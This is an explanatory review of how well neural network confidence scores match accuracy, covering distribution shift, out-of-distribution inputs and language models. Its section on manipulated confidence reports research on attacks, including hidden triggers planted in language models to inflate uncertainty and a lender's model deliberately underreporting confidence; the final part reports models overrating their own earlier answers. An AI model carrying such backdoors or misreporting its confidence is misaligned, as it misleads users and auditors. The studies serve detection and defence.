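Hekler and colleagues tested older and newer networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as snow, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. As severity increased, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the older networks rose, while that of the newer ones fell even as they made more mistakes. On ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, ECE rose by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points for the older networks and fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer ones.

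This was only partly because the newer networks started out underconfident. Their scores also stayed closer to their accuracy as it fell, and ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shift. On a third set, ImageNet-A, the older networks' calibration became much worse while that of the newer ones held steady. This comparison is less fair, because ImageNet-A was built from images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies. A ResNet-50's accuracy on them is bound to be very low, so almost any confident score counts as overconfidence.

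Correcting confidence scores beforehand can worsen calibration. On the two most severe levels of ImageNet-C, every correction method that Hekler and colleagues tried worsened EVA's calibration. Temperature scaling raised its expected calibration error by 1.8 points at level four and 3.4 points at level five. Correction improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A.

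Temperature scaling can make an underconfident network's calibration worse when conditions change. Suppose such a network has an accuracy of 86% and an average score of 77%, and temperature scaling raises the average score to 86%. In fog, the accuracy drops to 70%. If the average score drops by nine points with or without the correction, the uncorrected network ends up at 68%, two points too low, and the corrected one at 77%, seven points too high. The correction removed the underconfidence that would have offset the larger drop in accuracy. For the ResNet and the Vision Transformer, correction helped on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A. Even where correction did harm, the newer networks had a lower ECE after it than the older ones.

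The failure was much larger on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight had been trained on satellite or aerial images, seven on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a final layer on top of it, a common way to use such models. On clean images from four data sets, the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and those trained on ordinary photographs both had an accuracy of about 84% and an ECE between 3% and 4%.

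They then added artificial clouds at five levels, from about a fifth of the pixels to complete cover. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, since an engineer would not normally have labelled cloudy images in advance. At the third level, average accuracy over all encoders had fallen from 84% to 34%:

| ECE at cloud level 3 | Before temperature scaling | After |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite encoders | 40.0% | 40.3% |
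| General-purpose encoders | 24.1% | 25.1% |

Nearly all of this error was overconfidence. Temperature scaling had almost no effect, probably because the networks were already close to calibrated on clean images, so the best temperature for those images was near 1 and barely changed the scores. Simulated sensor noise harmed calibration even more than clouds did. Motion blur was milder, and 13 of the 16 encoders kept their ECE below 20% at the third level.

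Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have avoided the problem. Lehmann and colleagues compared the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and at the third cloud level, and found them almost unrelated (Kendall's τ was 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones). Withholding uncertain answers did not help much either, because the gain in accuracy from dropping the least confident tenth shrank to nothing as the corruption grew more severe. The scores had become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, as well as less well calibrated, so a better cut-off would not have solved the problem.

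These tests are harsh, and average accuracy fell to 15% under complete cloud cover, where an image may no longer contain the information needed to classify it. Wrong labels are understandable in that case, but high scores are still unjustified, because a network without that information should give every class a low score.

The satellite encoders were more overconfident than the other group at every level of all three corruptions, and their features changed less when the image deteriorated. If the final layer receives nearly the same features, it produces nearly the same score, whether or not the answer is still right. Lehmann and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis, which is appropriate because the two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, and the Panopticon encoder had very stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

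### Fine-tuning and shifts between hospitals

ImageNet networks are tested under unusually favourable conditions, with over a million training images and a test set from the same source. Hekler and colleagues therefore fine-tuned four of their architectures on medical images: breast ultrasound, skin lesions, retinal scans and children's chest X-rays. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, whereas in 2021 the networks without convolutions had been among the best. Hekler and colleagues suggest that convolutions suit the local patterns in standardised medical images, but they did not test this explanation.

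The researchers also corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, some general, such as blur, and some typical of clinics, such as black corners or written characters. ECE rose with the error rate for every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen under shift on ImageNet. Since the architectures were the same, the earlier robustness must have come largely from training, and the researchers point to pretraining on huge numbers of similar images. A developer with a new task can therefore rely less on the 2021 conclusion about architecture.

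Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three medical sets. The more flexible methods, which had done best on ImageNet, were less reliable than temperature scaling on the medical sets. The breast ultrasound set has only 780 images, and only some of them are used for testing, so some of its ECE is bound to be noise.

Artificial corruptions are convenient because researchers can set their strength, but real shifts often change several things at once. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that arose in the collection of the data:

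| Task | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour detection in tissue slides | 2 | staining procedure |
| Breast density in mammograms | 4 | scanner |
| Disease in chest X-rays | 2 | scanner, patients, frequency of disease |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | scanner, patients, frequency of disease |
| Wildlife photographs | 182 | location, frequency of species |
| Animals | 17 | subtypes within each class |
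| Animals and objects | 30 | subtypes within each class |
| Photographs against other image types | 345 | type of image, frequency of classes |

Without any later correction, the best-calibrated scores on shifted images came from networks trained with both label smoothing and entropy regularisation. The second technique subtracts a multiple of the entropy from the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α · H(p), with H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

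The entropy H(p) is largest when all classes have equal probability, so rewarding it encourages the network to spread out its probability. The combination gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On the two tasks where only the subtypes within each class change, its ECE was half that of networks trained with plain cross-entropy. Neither technique alone was as consistent. After post-hoc calibration, however, the choice of training loss no longer made a consistent difference.

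Roschewitz and colleagues found that the most effective correction for a single network was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the familiar images on which they fitted the temperature. Adding about one texture for every ten familiar images generally worked well. With the textures included, temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a newer method designed to handle shift, on both medical images and photographs. The textures presumably help by lowering the scores overall, because no class is right for them.

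If so, the same images should make calibration worse on familiar data, and on several tasks they did. This trade-off showed up on five of the eight data sets. It is hard to avoid for any correction that uses only the network's outputs. Suppose answers with a certain set of logits are right 95% of the time on images from the old scanner and 80% of the time on those from the new one. The correction has to assign one score s to both groups, and for every s

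|s − 0.95| + |s − 0.80| ≥ 0.15

A score of 95% matches the classifier's accuracy on the old scanner's images but is 15 points too high for the new scanner's, where 80% would be correct. Lowering the score from 95% towards 80% reduces the error on the new scanner but increases it on the old one by the same amount. Lehmann and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they replaced the final layer of their satellite networks with a different statistical model. The change roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the expected calibration error (ECE) on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%.

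A correction could avoid the trade-off if it used further information to tell the two scanners apart. One method does this by measuring how far the network's internal representation of an image is from those of familiar images, and adjusting the temperature for each image accordingly. It had done very well on artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the real shifts, it clearly helped with mammograms, made little difference on many other tasks and worsened some results on tissue slides.

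This history is a reason for caution about *TrustMix* (2026), a new method that needs only familiar images for fitting. At the highest corruption level on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it had the lowest ECE or was statistically tied for the lowest. Its gains in log loss were less consistent, and the tests used the same kind of artificial corruptions on which earlier methods looked best.

Pretraining helped more reliably. Roschewitz and colleagues found that networks fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data, were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. A separate comparison showed that the improvement came from pretraining, not from the networks' larger size. Ensembles of these fine-tuned networks, with temperature scaling applied to each one before averaging, gave the best results overall.

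The satellite study does not contradict this. Lehmann and colleagues did not fine-tune their foundation models, and compared them with networks pretrained on ordinary photographs. They found that pretraining on images from the right field does not guarantee calibrated scores when conditions change.

A correction fitted on one data set can work on another. *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026) fitted isotonic regression on validation images and tested nine models on an outside data set of eye photographs. The Brier score improved for eight models and worsened slightly for the ninth, from 0.180 to 0.190. Such a correction can carry over as long as the relation between score and accuracy stays roughly the same on the new images, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether it does.

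### Whose labels count as right

Every figure so far compares the network's answer with a single label per image, often chosen by vote. Suppose 51 people look at a small, blurred photograph, and 36 call it a cat while 15 call it a dog. The recorded label is then "cat". If a network's answers reliably match the majority's on such pictures, its scores must be near 100% to be calibrated against the recorded labels, even though only 71% of the people called the photograph a cat.

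Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, use this second standard. They define calibration in the usual way, except that an answer counts as right if it matches the label of a randomly chosen annotator. They illustrate the difference with artificial data in three clusters, where the true labels in the middle cluster split 70 to 30 but the majority label is always the same. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority labels gave a temperature of 0.62, which raised the confidence scores. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn in the true proportions, an increase that can't be detected from majority labels alone.

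The effect also occurs with real annotators. In the CIFAR-10H data set, about 51 people labelled each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 97.3%, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels left an ECE of 4.29% when measured against the annotators' votes. Fitting the same method to the vote proportions reduced the ECE to 1.51%. The fitted temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with vote proportions, so using majority labels softened the predictions too little. A far more flexible correction, also fitted to majority labels, did no better, with an ECE of 4.46%.

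Better calibration labels do not require many annotators per image. If the calibration set contains one randomly chosen annotator's label for each image instead of the majority label, the ECE is 1.53%, practically the same as with all 51 labels per image. Random labels preserve information about annotator disagreement that majority voting discards. Their average cross-entropy loss equals the loss against the full label proportions, and with 5,000 images the random variation averages out.

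*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the same effect with the Brier score. For three sizes of ResNet and six language models, it compared a temperature fitted to single labels with one fitted to the proportions of annotators who chose each label. The second temperature scored better in all nine cases, which was nearly guaranteed because it was chosen to minimise the Brier score on similar data. The size of the improvement is therefore more informative. It averaged 0.003 for images and 0.079 for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

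The small figure for images is consistent with Tao and colleagues' results, because the Brier score squares errors and a four-point gap squared is only 0.0016. Their Brier scores for the ResNet-50 differ by just 0.002 between the two temperatures. For photographs of everyday things, annotator disagreement adds at most a few points of overconfidence.

Disagreement among labelers may matter more in medicine. On two sets of skin lesion images, Tao and colleagues found that temperature scaling on majority labels left an ECE of 17% to 25%. But they simulated the dermatologists' disagreement, using the same rate of confusion for every image of a given condition. Real dermatologists probably disagree more on hard cases than on obvious ones, so the ECE with real labels could be quite different.

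Whether a network is well calibrated also depends on what its score is supposed to predict. If a biopsy can settle whether a lesion is a melanoma, and answers scored at 95% are right 95% of the time, the network is calibrated in the usual sense, even if a quarter of dermatologists would have given a different answer. A traffic sign likewise shows one speed limit, however many people misread a blurred photograph of it. The spread of opinion is the better standard when the label records a judgement that no further evidence can settle.

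### When to expect overconfidence

Jöckel and Kläs wrote that in-model estimates tend to be overconfident "if not calibrated", but whether a network had been calibrated did not reliably predict whether it was overconfident. The newer ImageNet networks had scores that were too low without any calibration, while temperature scaling did not prevent the satellite networks' scores from being far too high under cloud.

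Training history is a better guide to how well calibrated a network is on images like those it was trained on. Many passes over a small data set, with plain cross-entropy and targets of exactly 1, make overconfidence likely. Heavy pretraining and softened targets make it less likely and can cause underconfidence. A few hundred or a few thousand labelled images are enough to detect either problem, and a correction with a single fitted parameter usually removes most of it.

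Under distribution shift, a large drop in accuracy is the main warning sign of overconfidence, because confidence scores seldom fall as far. A network that was calibrated before the shift then usually becomes overconfident. Fitting a temperature on clean photographs therefore does little to prevent overconfidence in the car with the dirty lens. The developers would need labelled photographs taken through dirty lenses, and even then no single temperature would suit both clean and dirty lenses if the same scores corresponded to different accuracies.

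## High confidence on unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A traffic sign in fog still belongs to one of the network's classes, but a car's camera also picks up billboards, shop logos and stickers on lorries, for which every class is wrong. Most classifiers rely on the assumption that the data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. Recognising inputs that break it is a separate research field, usually called out-of-distribution detection.

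The softmax function makes the task harder because it depends only on the differences between logits. The misread speed limit sign had logits of 7, 2 and 1. A shop logo that resembled no sign could get logits of −3, −8 and −9, and its top score would also be 99.1% because the differences are the same. A network could indicate "none of these" by giving all classes equal logits, which with three classes lowers the top score to 33%. But a blurred sign that could equally well be any of the three would produce the same output. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a network to give the logo equal logits, since every training image belongs to one of the classes.

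### Why confidence can grow with distance from the data

In a large family of neural networks, confidence scores rise as inputs become less like the training data, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. These networks are built on the ReLU function, max(0, t), which passes positive signals on and replaces negative ones with zero.

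For a given input, each hidden unit of such a network is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its logits follow a linear formula with a constant added:

f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row for each class. N hidden units have at most 2ᴺ on-off patterns, so the input space splits into a finite number of regions, each with its own V and a. The regions are convex, meaning the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

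Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The input moves away from the origin along a ray. Once the ray has left a region it can't come back, because convexity would then place the whole stretch in between inside that region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must at some point enter one and stay there for good. From then on, a single formula gives the logits, and the gap between classes k and l is

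fₖ(αx) − fₗ(αx) = α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The last term is constant, so the gap grows in proportion to the distance. If k is the class whose logit grows fastest, all its gaps to the other classes go to infinity and its softmax score goes to 1.

With two classes and no constant term, a gap of 1 gives a score of 73%. Ten times as far out, the gap is 10 and the score is 99.995%. A temperature of 2 halves that gap to 5 and lowers the score to 99.3%. But at twice that distance, the scaled gap is 10 again, so any fixed temperature only makes the score rise farther out. Withholding low-scoring answers doesn't help either, because these answers have the highest scores.

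The theorem requires that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If two classes had identical rows, the gap between their scores would stay constant however far the input moved within that region. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine this happening in a normally trained network. Unless the network's outputs are constant, a failure in one region would exempt only the inputs in that region. The result also holds only for "almost any" direction, because two classes can tie for the fastest growth along a few exceptional rays.

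The restriction to ReLU matters more, and *Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns that writers often overstate the scope of results of this kind. Some networks use layer normalisation, which rescales the signals for each input separately. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) points out that logits computed after this step stay bounded, so the score can't get arbitrarily close to 100%. The bound may be of little practical use, though, because if it allows a gap of 10 between logits, it also allows a score of 99.995%.

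The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because its proof needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. It is more relevant to inputs with no upper limit, such as time in a forecast. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to networks in which only some of the inputs grow. In its experiments, predictions reached their limiting behaviour at practical horizons, such as a few years beyond the observed data.

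High confidence far away is not a property of every classifier trained with cross-entropy. A radial basis function network computes each logit from the input's distances to the training examples xₗ:

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ · exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

Far from all the examples, every term vanishes, the logits approach zero together, and each of the K classes gets a score near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved how far is far enough. Let r be the distance to the nearest training example and A the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients. All scores lie within ε of 1/K if

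r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) )

For ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every score is between 9% and 11% once r exceeds about 2.6. Hein and colleagues described obtaining a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

### Noise, house numbers and classrooms

To see what happens with inputs that do fit into the range of an image, Hein and colleagues trained networks on one set of pictures and recorded their average confidence score on others. They compared ordinary training with two modified versions. In the first, half of every training batch was blurred random noise, and the loss penalised any score on it above the minimum. The other version went further and, near each noise image, looked for the variant with the highest score and penalised that one. For a network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the average scores were:

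| Test images | Ordinary training | With noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

The lowest possible top score with ten classes is 10%, so the modified training worked perfectly on noise, and it did not reduce accuracy. But the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise, and scores on photographs of unfamiliar objects and rooms hardly changed. The benefit depended on how different the unfamiliar images were from the familiar ones. For a network trained on house numbers, the average score on classrooms did fall from 72% to 15%.

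Ordinary scores are still of some use here, since they were lower on average for every foreign set except the worst-case noise than for the familiar images. A common measure of this difference is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, where 50% amounts to guessing. It was 86% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, but a cut-off that let through 95% of the familiar images also let through 72% of the foreign ones. Similar objects are still hard to tell apart in this way. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 86% to 87% for the same pair of data sets, and 87% to 94% against house numbers, depending on the training method.

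*Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) describes how a system that turns softmax scores into a list of possible diagnoses might return only "tuberculosis" for a picture that isn't medical. This could happen in a clinic if someone uploads the wrong file.

Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem's construction by multiplying random noise by the smallest factor that brought the confidence score to 99.9%. The typical factor was 8 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 45 for the one trained on worst-case noise, so the modified training made more scaling necessary but did not prevent the high scores. When they forced the scaled noise back into the range of valid images, more than 98% of the results still scored above 95% with each of the four ordinary networks. With training on worst-case noise, the share was between 0% and 3.4% for three of the networks but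 50% for the one trained on house numbers.

### A class for everything else

Training on stand-ins for unfamiliar data is still a widely adopted remedy, according to *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026). Engineers can train the network to give all classes equal scores on the stand-ins, a method known as outlier exposure, or add a class called "none". But the theorem still applies to a network with an ordinary "none" class. Far from the data, that class's logit is linear like all the others, so in some directions another class's logit will grow faster.

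Rashid and colleagues changed how the extra logit grows. Let G(x) be the list of features that the network's last layer receives. A known class c and the extra class get the logits

z_c = w_c · G(x) + b_c

z_extra = w · G(x)² + b, with every entry of w positive

where the square applies to each feature separately. Suppose there is a single feature of size t, and the two logits are t and 0.01t². At t = 10 the known class leads by 10 to 1. At t = 100 they are level, and at t = 1,000 the extra class leads by 10,000 to 1,000. Rashid and colleagues proved that with this design no known class's score can approach 100% as the input moves away, and that in ReLU networks, under a condition like the one on rows above, the extra class wins in almost every direction.

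The extra class was trained on 300,000 unrelated pictures. The table shows the share of foreign inputs that were accepted as familiar when the cut-off was set to accept 95% of the familiar images. "Far away" means noise multiplied by 10,000, and "other images" is an average over six test sets, some of which consist of noise.

| | CIFAR-10: far away | CIFAR-10: other images | CIFAR-100: far away | CIFAR-100: other images |
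|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 51% | 100% | 77% |
| Outlier exposure | 100% | 12% | 100% | 60% |
| Ordinary "none" class | 20% | 6% | 20% | 28% |
| Squared extra class | 0% | 6% | 0% | 26% |

The squared logit works as proved. On images a camera might really take, it does about as well as the ordinary "none" class, so the improvement there comes from the 300,000 pictures and the extra class rather than from the theorem. The ordinary class's 20% is an average over five runs, with a margin of error of 20 points. One complete failure and four perfect runs would give that result, and a developer who tested only one network could easily have missed the danger.

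### Changing the score without changing the answer

People can also produce misplaced confidence on purpose. Changes too small for a viewer to notice can make a network mislabel an image, and the confidence score does not reveal the manipulation. The ordinary network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 100% on manipulated CIFAR-10 pictures, and a genuine picture got a higher score than a manipulated one in only 3% of pairs.

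Manipulating only the confidence scores does not show up in an accuracy check, as a wrong label would, because the label depends only on which logit is largest. For example, a network might label eight of ten pictures correctly. If the scores of those eight drop to 55% and the scores of the two mistakes rise to 95%, accuracy is still 80%. But a clinic that accepts only answers above 90% would then accept only the two mistakes.

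*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) showed that an attacker can make a network's confidence misleading without lowering its accuracy. One attack, on a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changed pixels by at most half a percent of the brightness range and used no access to the network's internals. Accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but the error rate among answers above a confidence cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs, rose from 7% to 44%. In another attack, with full access to an EfficientNet, nearly all of the most confident fifth of the network's answers were wrong, while its overall accuracy stayed at 78%. The attacker needs to know the right answers or have a good way of guessing them.

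Calibration is just as vulnerable to manipulated inputs. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) raised a ResNet-50's calibration error on ImageNet from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted labels. The error of a network hardened against ordinary manipulation rose less, from a higher starting point of 9.0% to 13.5% in the worst case they report for input changes of the same size. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends attacks of this kind to networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

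An attacker can also manipulate the model itself. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) planted hidden triggers in four language models that answer multiple-choice questions. When a question contained the trigger, the model spread its probability over the options but kept the same top answer. With the simplest trigger, uncertainty rose on 97% to 100% of test questions. This measure counts any rise, however small, so it shows how reliably the trigger worked but not how much harm it did. On medical questions, the rate for one model, Mistral, was only 57%. Three defences tested on Mistral with the original task left the attack's success rate at 100%, 98% and 77%.

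A model can also do harm by reporting too little confidence, which a company might welcome. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) describe a lender that avoids rejecting unwanted customers outright by having its model report low confidence and then sending them into a tedious review. In a test on credit data, the researchers targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy was 91.7% without the manipulation and 91.8% with it. The expected calibration error rose from 0.9% to 2.9%, which many auditors would still consider good. The manipulation was visible only in the confidence bin containing the targeted applicants, where the calibration gap was 11 points.

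### Defences and their limits

Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit that checks calibration in every confidence bin. The provider runs its model on reference data and supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the results are genuine without revealing the model. The reference data must include enough people from the targeted group, or the audit will miss the miscalibration. A failed audit does not prove bad intent, since miscalibration has many innocent causes. The proof took under half a second per applicant for the credit model, but an estimated 333 seconds per picture for a large image network, or almost four days for a thousand pictures.

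Against manipulated inputs, Emde and colleagues calculate how bad the scores can get. Their method starts from a classifier that averages over many noisy copies of each image. For such a classifier one can guarantee that a sufficiently small change leaves the label alone and keeps the score between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The worst possible Brier score for n images is then

(1/n) · [ Σ over right answers (1 − l)² + Σ over wrong answers u² ]

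If the limits are 0.70 and 0.95, a right answer adds at most 0.09 to the sum and a wrong one at most 0.90. The expected calibration error has no such simple formula, because a small change can push a score into a different bin, and Emde and colleagues only approximate the worst case.

Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, offer a cheaper bound that works with any finished network whose slope one can compute. For each bin it adds up three terms:

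miscalibration after the change ≤ measured gap + statistical margin + L · R

R is the largest change allowed, and L is how fast the score can vary as the image changes. On familiar medical images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins. It is not a strict guarantee because L is only an estimate, taken from the slope at the original image. For the smallest transformer, the bounds differed from the actual miscalibration by 32 to 45 percentage points on average, which is too loose for a clinic to judge whether to trust a score of 95%. The bounds failed more often under distribution shift, and Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step.

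### Why a network is a poor guard against its own weaknesses

A neural network's own confidence score comes from the same features, and usually the same logits, as its answer, so an input that causes a wrong label can also distort the score. For example, if a shop logo and a speed limit sign produce identical logits, no correction or threshold applied to those logits can separate them.

A network with a separate output for uncertainty can still be manipulated into accepting wrong answers. Galil and El-Yaniv tested SelectiveNet, which has a separate output that decides which answers to withhold. This output shares most of the network with the softmax output, and attacking one was enough to undermine the other. In one version, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 0.7% to 7.7% when the manipulation targeted the withholding output, and to 8.3% when it targeted the softmax score.

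Manipulated inputs misled an ensemble of separate networks less than a single network. The average error across cut-offs rose from 6% to 28% for an ensemble of five ResNet-50s, while a single ResNet-50 reached 44%. The ensemble's error still reached 18% when the researchers had prepared the manipulation on networks of other designs. Networks that learn from the same pictures evidently share some weaknesses, so a second network that examines the same photograph would not be an independent check, even though it would count as an outside-model estimate.

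A check is more independent of the network when it uses different information. A sticker on a speed limit sign can change the network's logits, but not the reading of a rain sensor or the car's satellite position. An uncertainty wrapper that uses only those factors would give the same estimate with or without the sticker, whereas the manipulation could affect a wrapper that also uses the network's score. The unchanged estimate would not reveal the sticker, however, because it only describes how often the network errs in that location and weather. It is valid only if stickers are as common on the road as they were in the test data.

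## Confidence in language models

An image classifier's softmax scores refer to a fixed list of classes. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its softmax scores refer to the possible next tokens. It therefore has a probability for every token it writes, but no ready-made probability that its answer is right. Researchers use four substitutes, all of them in-model estimates:

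| Estimate | How to obtain it | What calibration at 80% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | Read the softmax probability of the token that gives the answer, such as "B" | Of the answers whose token has 80%, 80% are right |
| P(True) | Show the model a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read the probability of "true" | Of the answers for which "true" has 80%, 80% are right |
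| Sample agreement | Put the same question many times and take the share of the most common answer | Where 80% of replies agree, the most common answer is right 80% of the time |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage or a phrase | Of the answers with a stated 80%, 80% are right |

The probability of an answer token is useful only if a single token determines the answer, as in a multiple-choice test. In free text, the model divides the probability among wordings with the same meaning. Suppose it gives 40% to "Paris", 35% to "It's Paris" and 20% to "The capital of France is Paris". The answer Paris then has a total probability of 95%, but no single wording has more than 40%.

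Sample agreement avoids this problem by grouping replies by meaning. But it applies to the most common answer, while a user normally sees a single reply. If 70% of the replies agree and the most common answer is right 70% of the time, a randomly drawn reply is right only 49% to 58% of the time, because the other 30% of replies give different answers.

A phrase such as "fairly sure" has to be assigned a number before its calibration can be measured. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) spaces seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. On that scale, "very high" counts as overconfident unless every answer with that label is right.

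### Why base models tend to be calibrated

A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text, with cross-entropy as its loss. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured sample agreement for base models and their assistant versions, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They drew 50 replies per question and, where needed, used a separate language model to group them by meaning. On two sets of maths problems and two sets of factual questions, nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. The smallest model was about as well calibrated as the largest.

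This is surprising, because nothing in their training refers to confidence in a whole answer. The explanation builds on the condition of Błasiok and colleagues, by which a predictor is calibrated if no rescoring can lower its loss. Take a group of questions on which a model gives its favourite answer 70%, while that answer is right only 60% of the time. If we count only the choice between the favourite and everything else, the average loss is

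−0.6 · log 0.7 − 0.4 · log 0.3 = 0.696

Lowering the favourite's probability to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Training on a very large amount of text should produce this simple improvement if the model is able to make it. Because the model writes token by token, it has to start shifting probability away from the favourite at the first token. To do that, it needs an internal estimate of how likely its reply is to have each possible meaning before it has written anything.

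Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no easy improvement remains. They also proved that a model with running estimates of its own final answer could make such an improvement with a small extra circuit. They assume that pretraining finds every easy improvement, so they present the whole mechanism as a conjecture.

In one test, researchers trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, how a model's own answers would be distributed. The more accurate these predictions were, the better calibrated the model was. This check doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a developer could use it to predict poor calibration before collecting any labels. However, the test covered only one family of models and one set of school maths problems.

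The argument doesn't apply when a model reasons step by step, because it then usually can't predict its final answer from the question. On the school maths problems, base models that reasoned in steps were underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but far fewer than 100% of their replies gave it. The theory also assumes that the questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for a test built around common misconceptions, where the answer people write most often is wrong.

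They say language models differ from image classifiers because developers stop training them before the loss on held-out text rises, rather than training longer to improve accuracy.

### What post-training changes

In post-training, companies turn a base model into an assistant by training it on example dialogues and then, usually, rewarding good replies. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one model, Mistral 7B. The version trained on example replies, still with cross-entropy, stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained on preferences between pairs of replies was clearly miscalibrated. This fits the theory, which gives no reason to expect calibration once training stops minimising a loss like cross-entropy.

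Post-training also teaches a chat format, in which markers separate the user's text from the assistant's. To find out whether the format itself does the damage, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran six open models on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and read the probabilities of the answer letters. These are the ECE values:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat format | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
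|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning added 13 percentage points on average, and the chat format added another three. Both made the models slightly more accurate. The damage varied greatly between families, from two points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma, so how a model is tuned must also matter.

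Gemma 3 4B got 42% of the questions wrong in chat format, and its ECE was also 0.42. A model that put nearly 100% on every answer it chose would have just this result. (The paper describes the ECE as covering all four options, but a model like that would then score only about 0.21, so the values seem to concern the chosen answer.)

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn and asked the models to state how likely it was to be correct. For every model, the stated percentages were less well calibrated than P(True), both before and after tuning. For the larger Llama, tuning and the chat format together raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.11 with P(True), and from 0.17 to 0.41 with stated percentages. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

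### More confidence in its own answers

Those totals come from conversations in which the option appeared as the assistant's own earlier reply. When the same option appeared in the user's message instead, the totals fell to between 135% and 243%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this difference ownership bias. The table shows how many percentage points higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own:

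| Method | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
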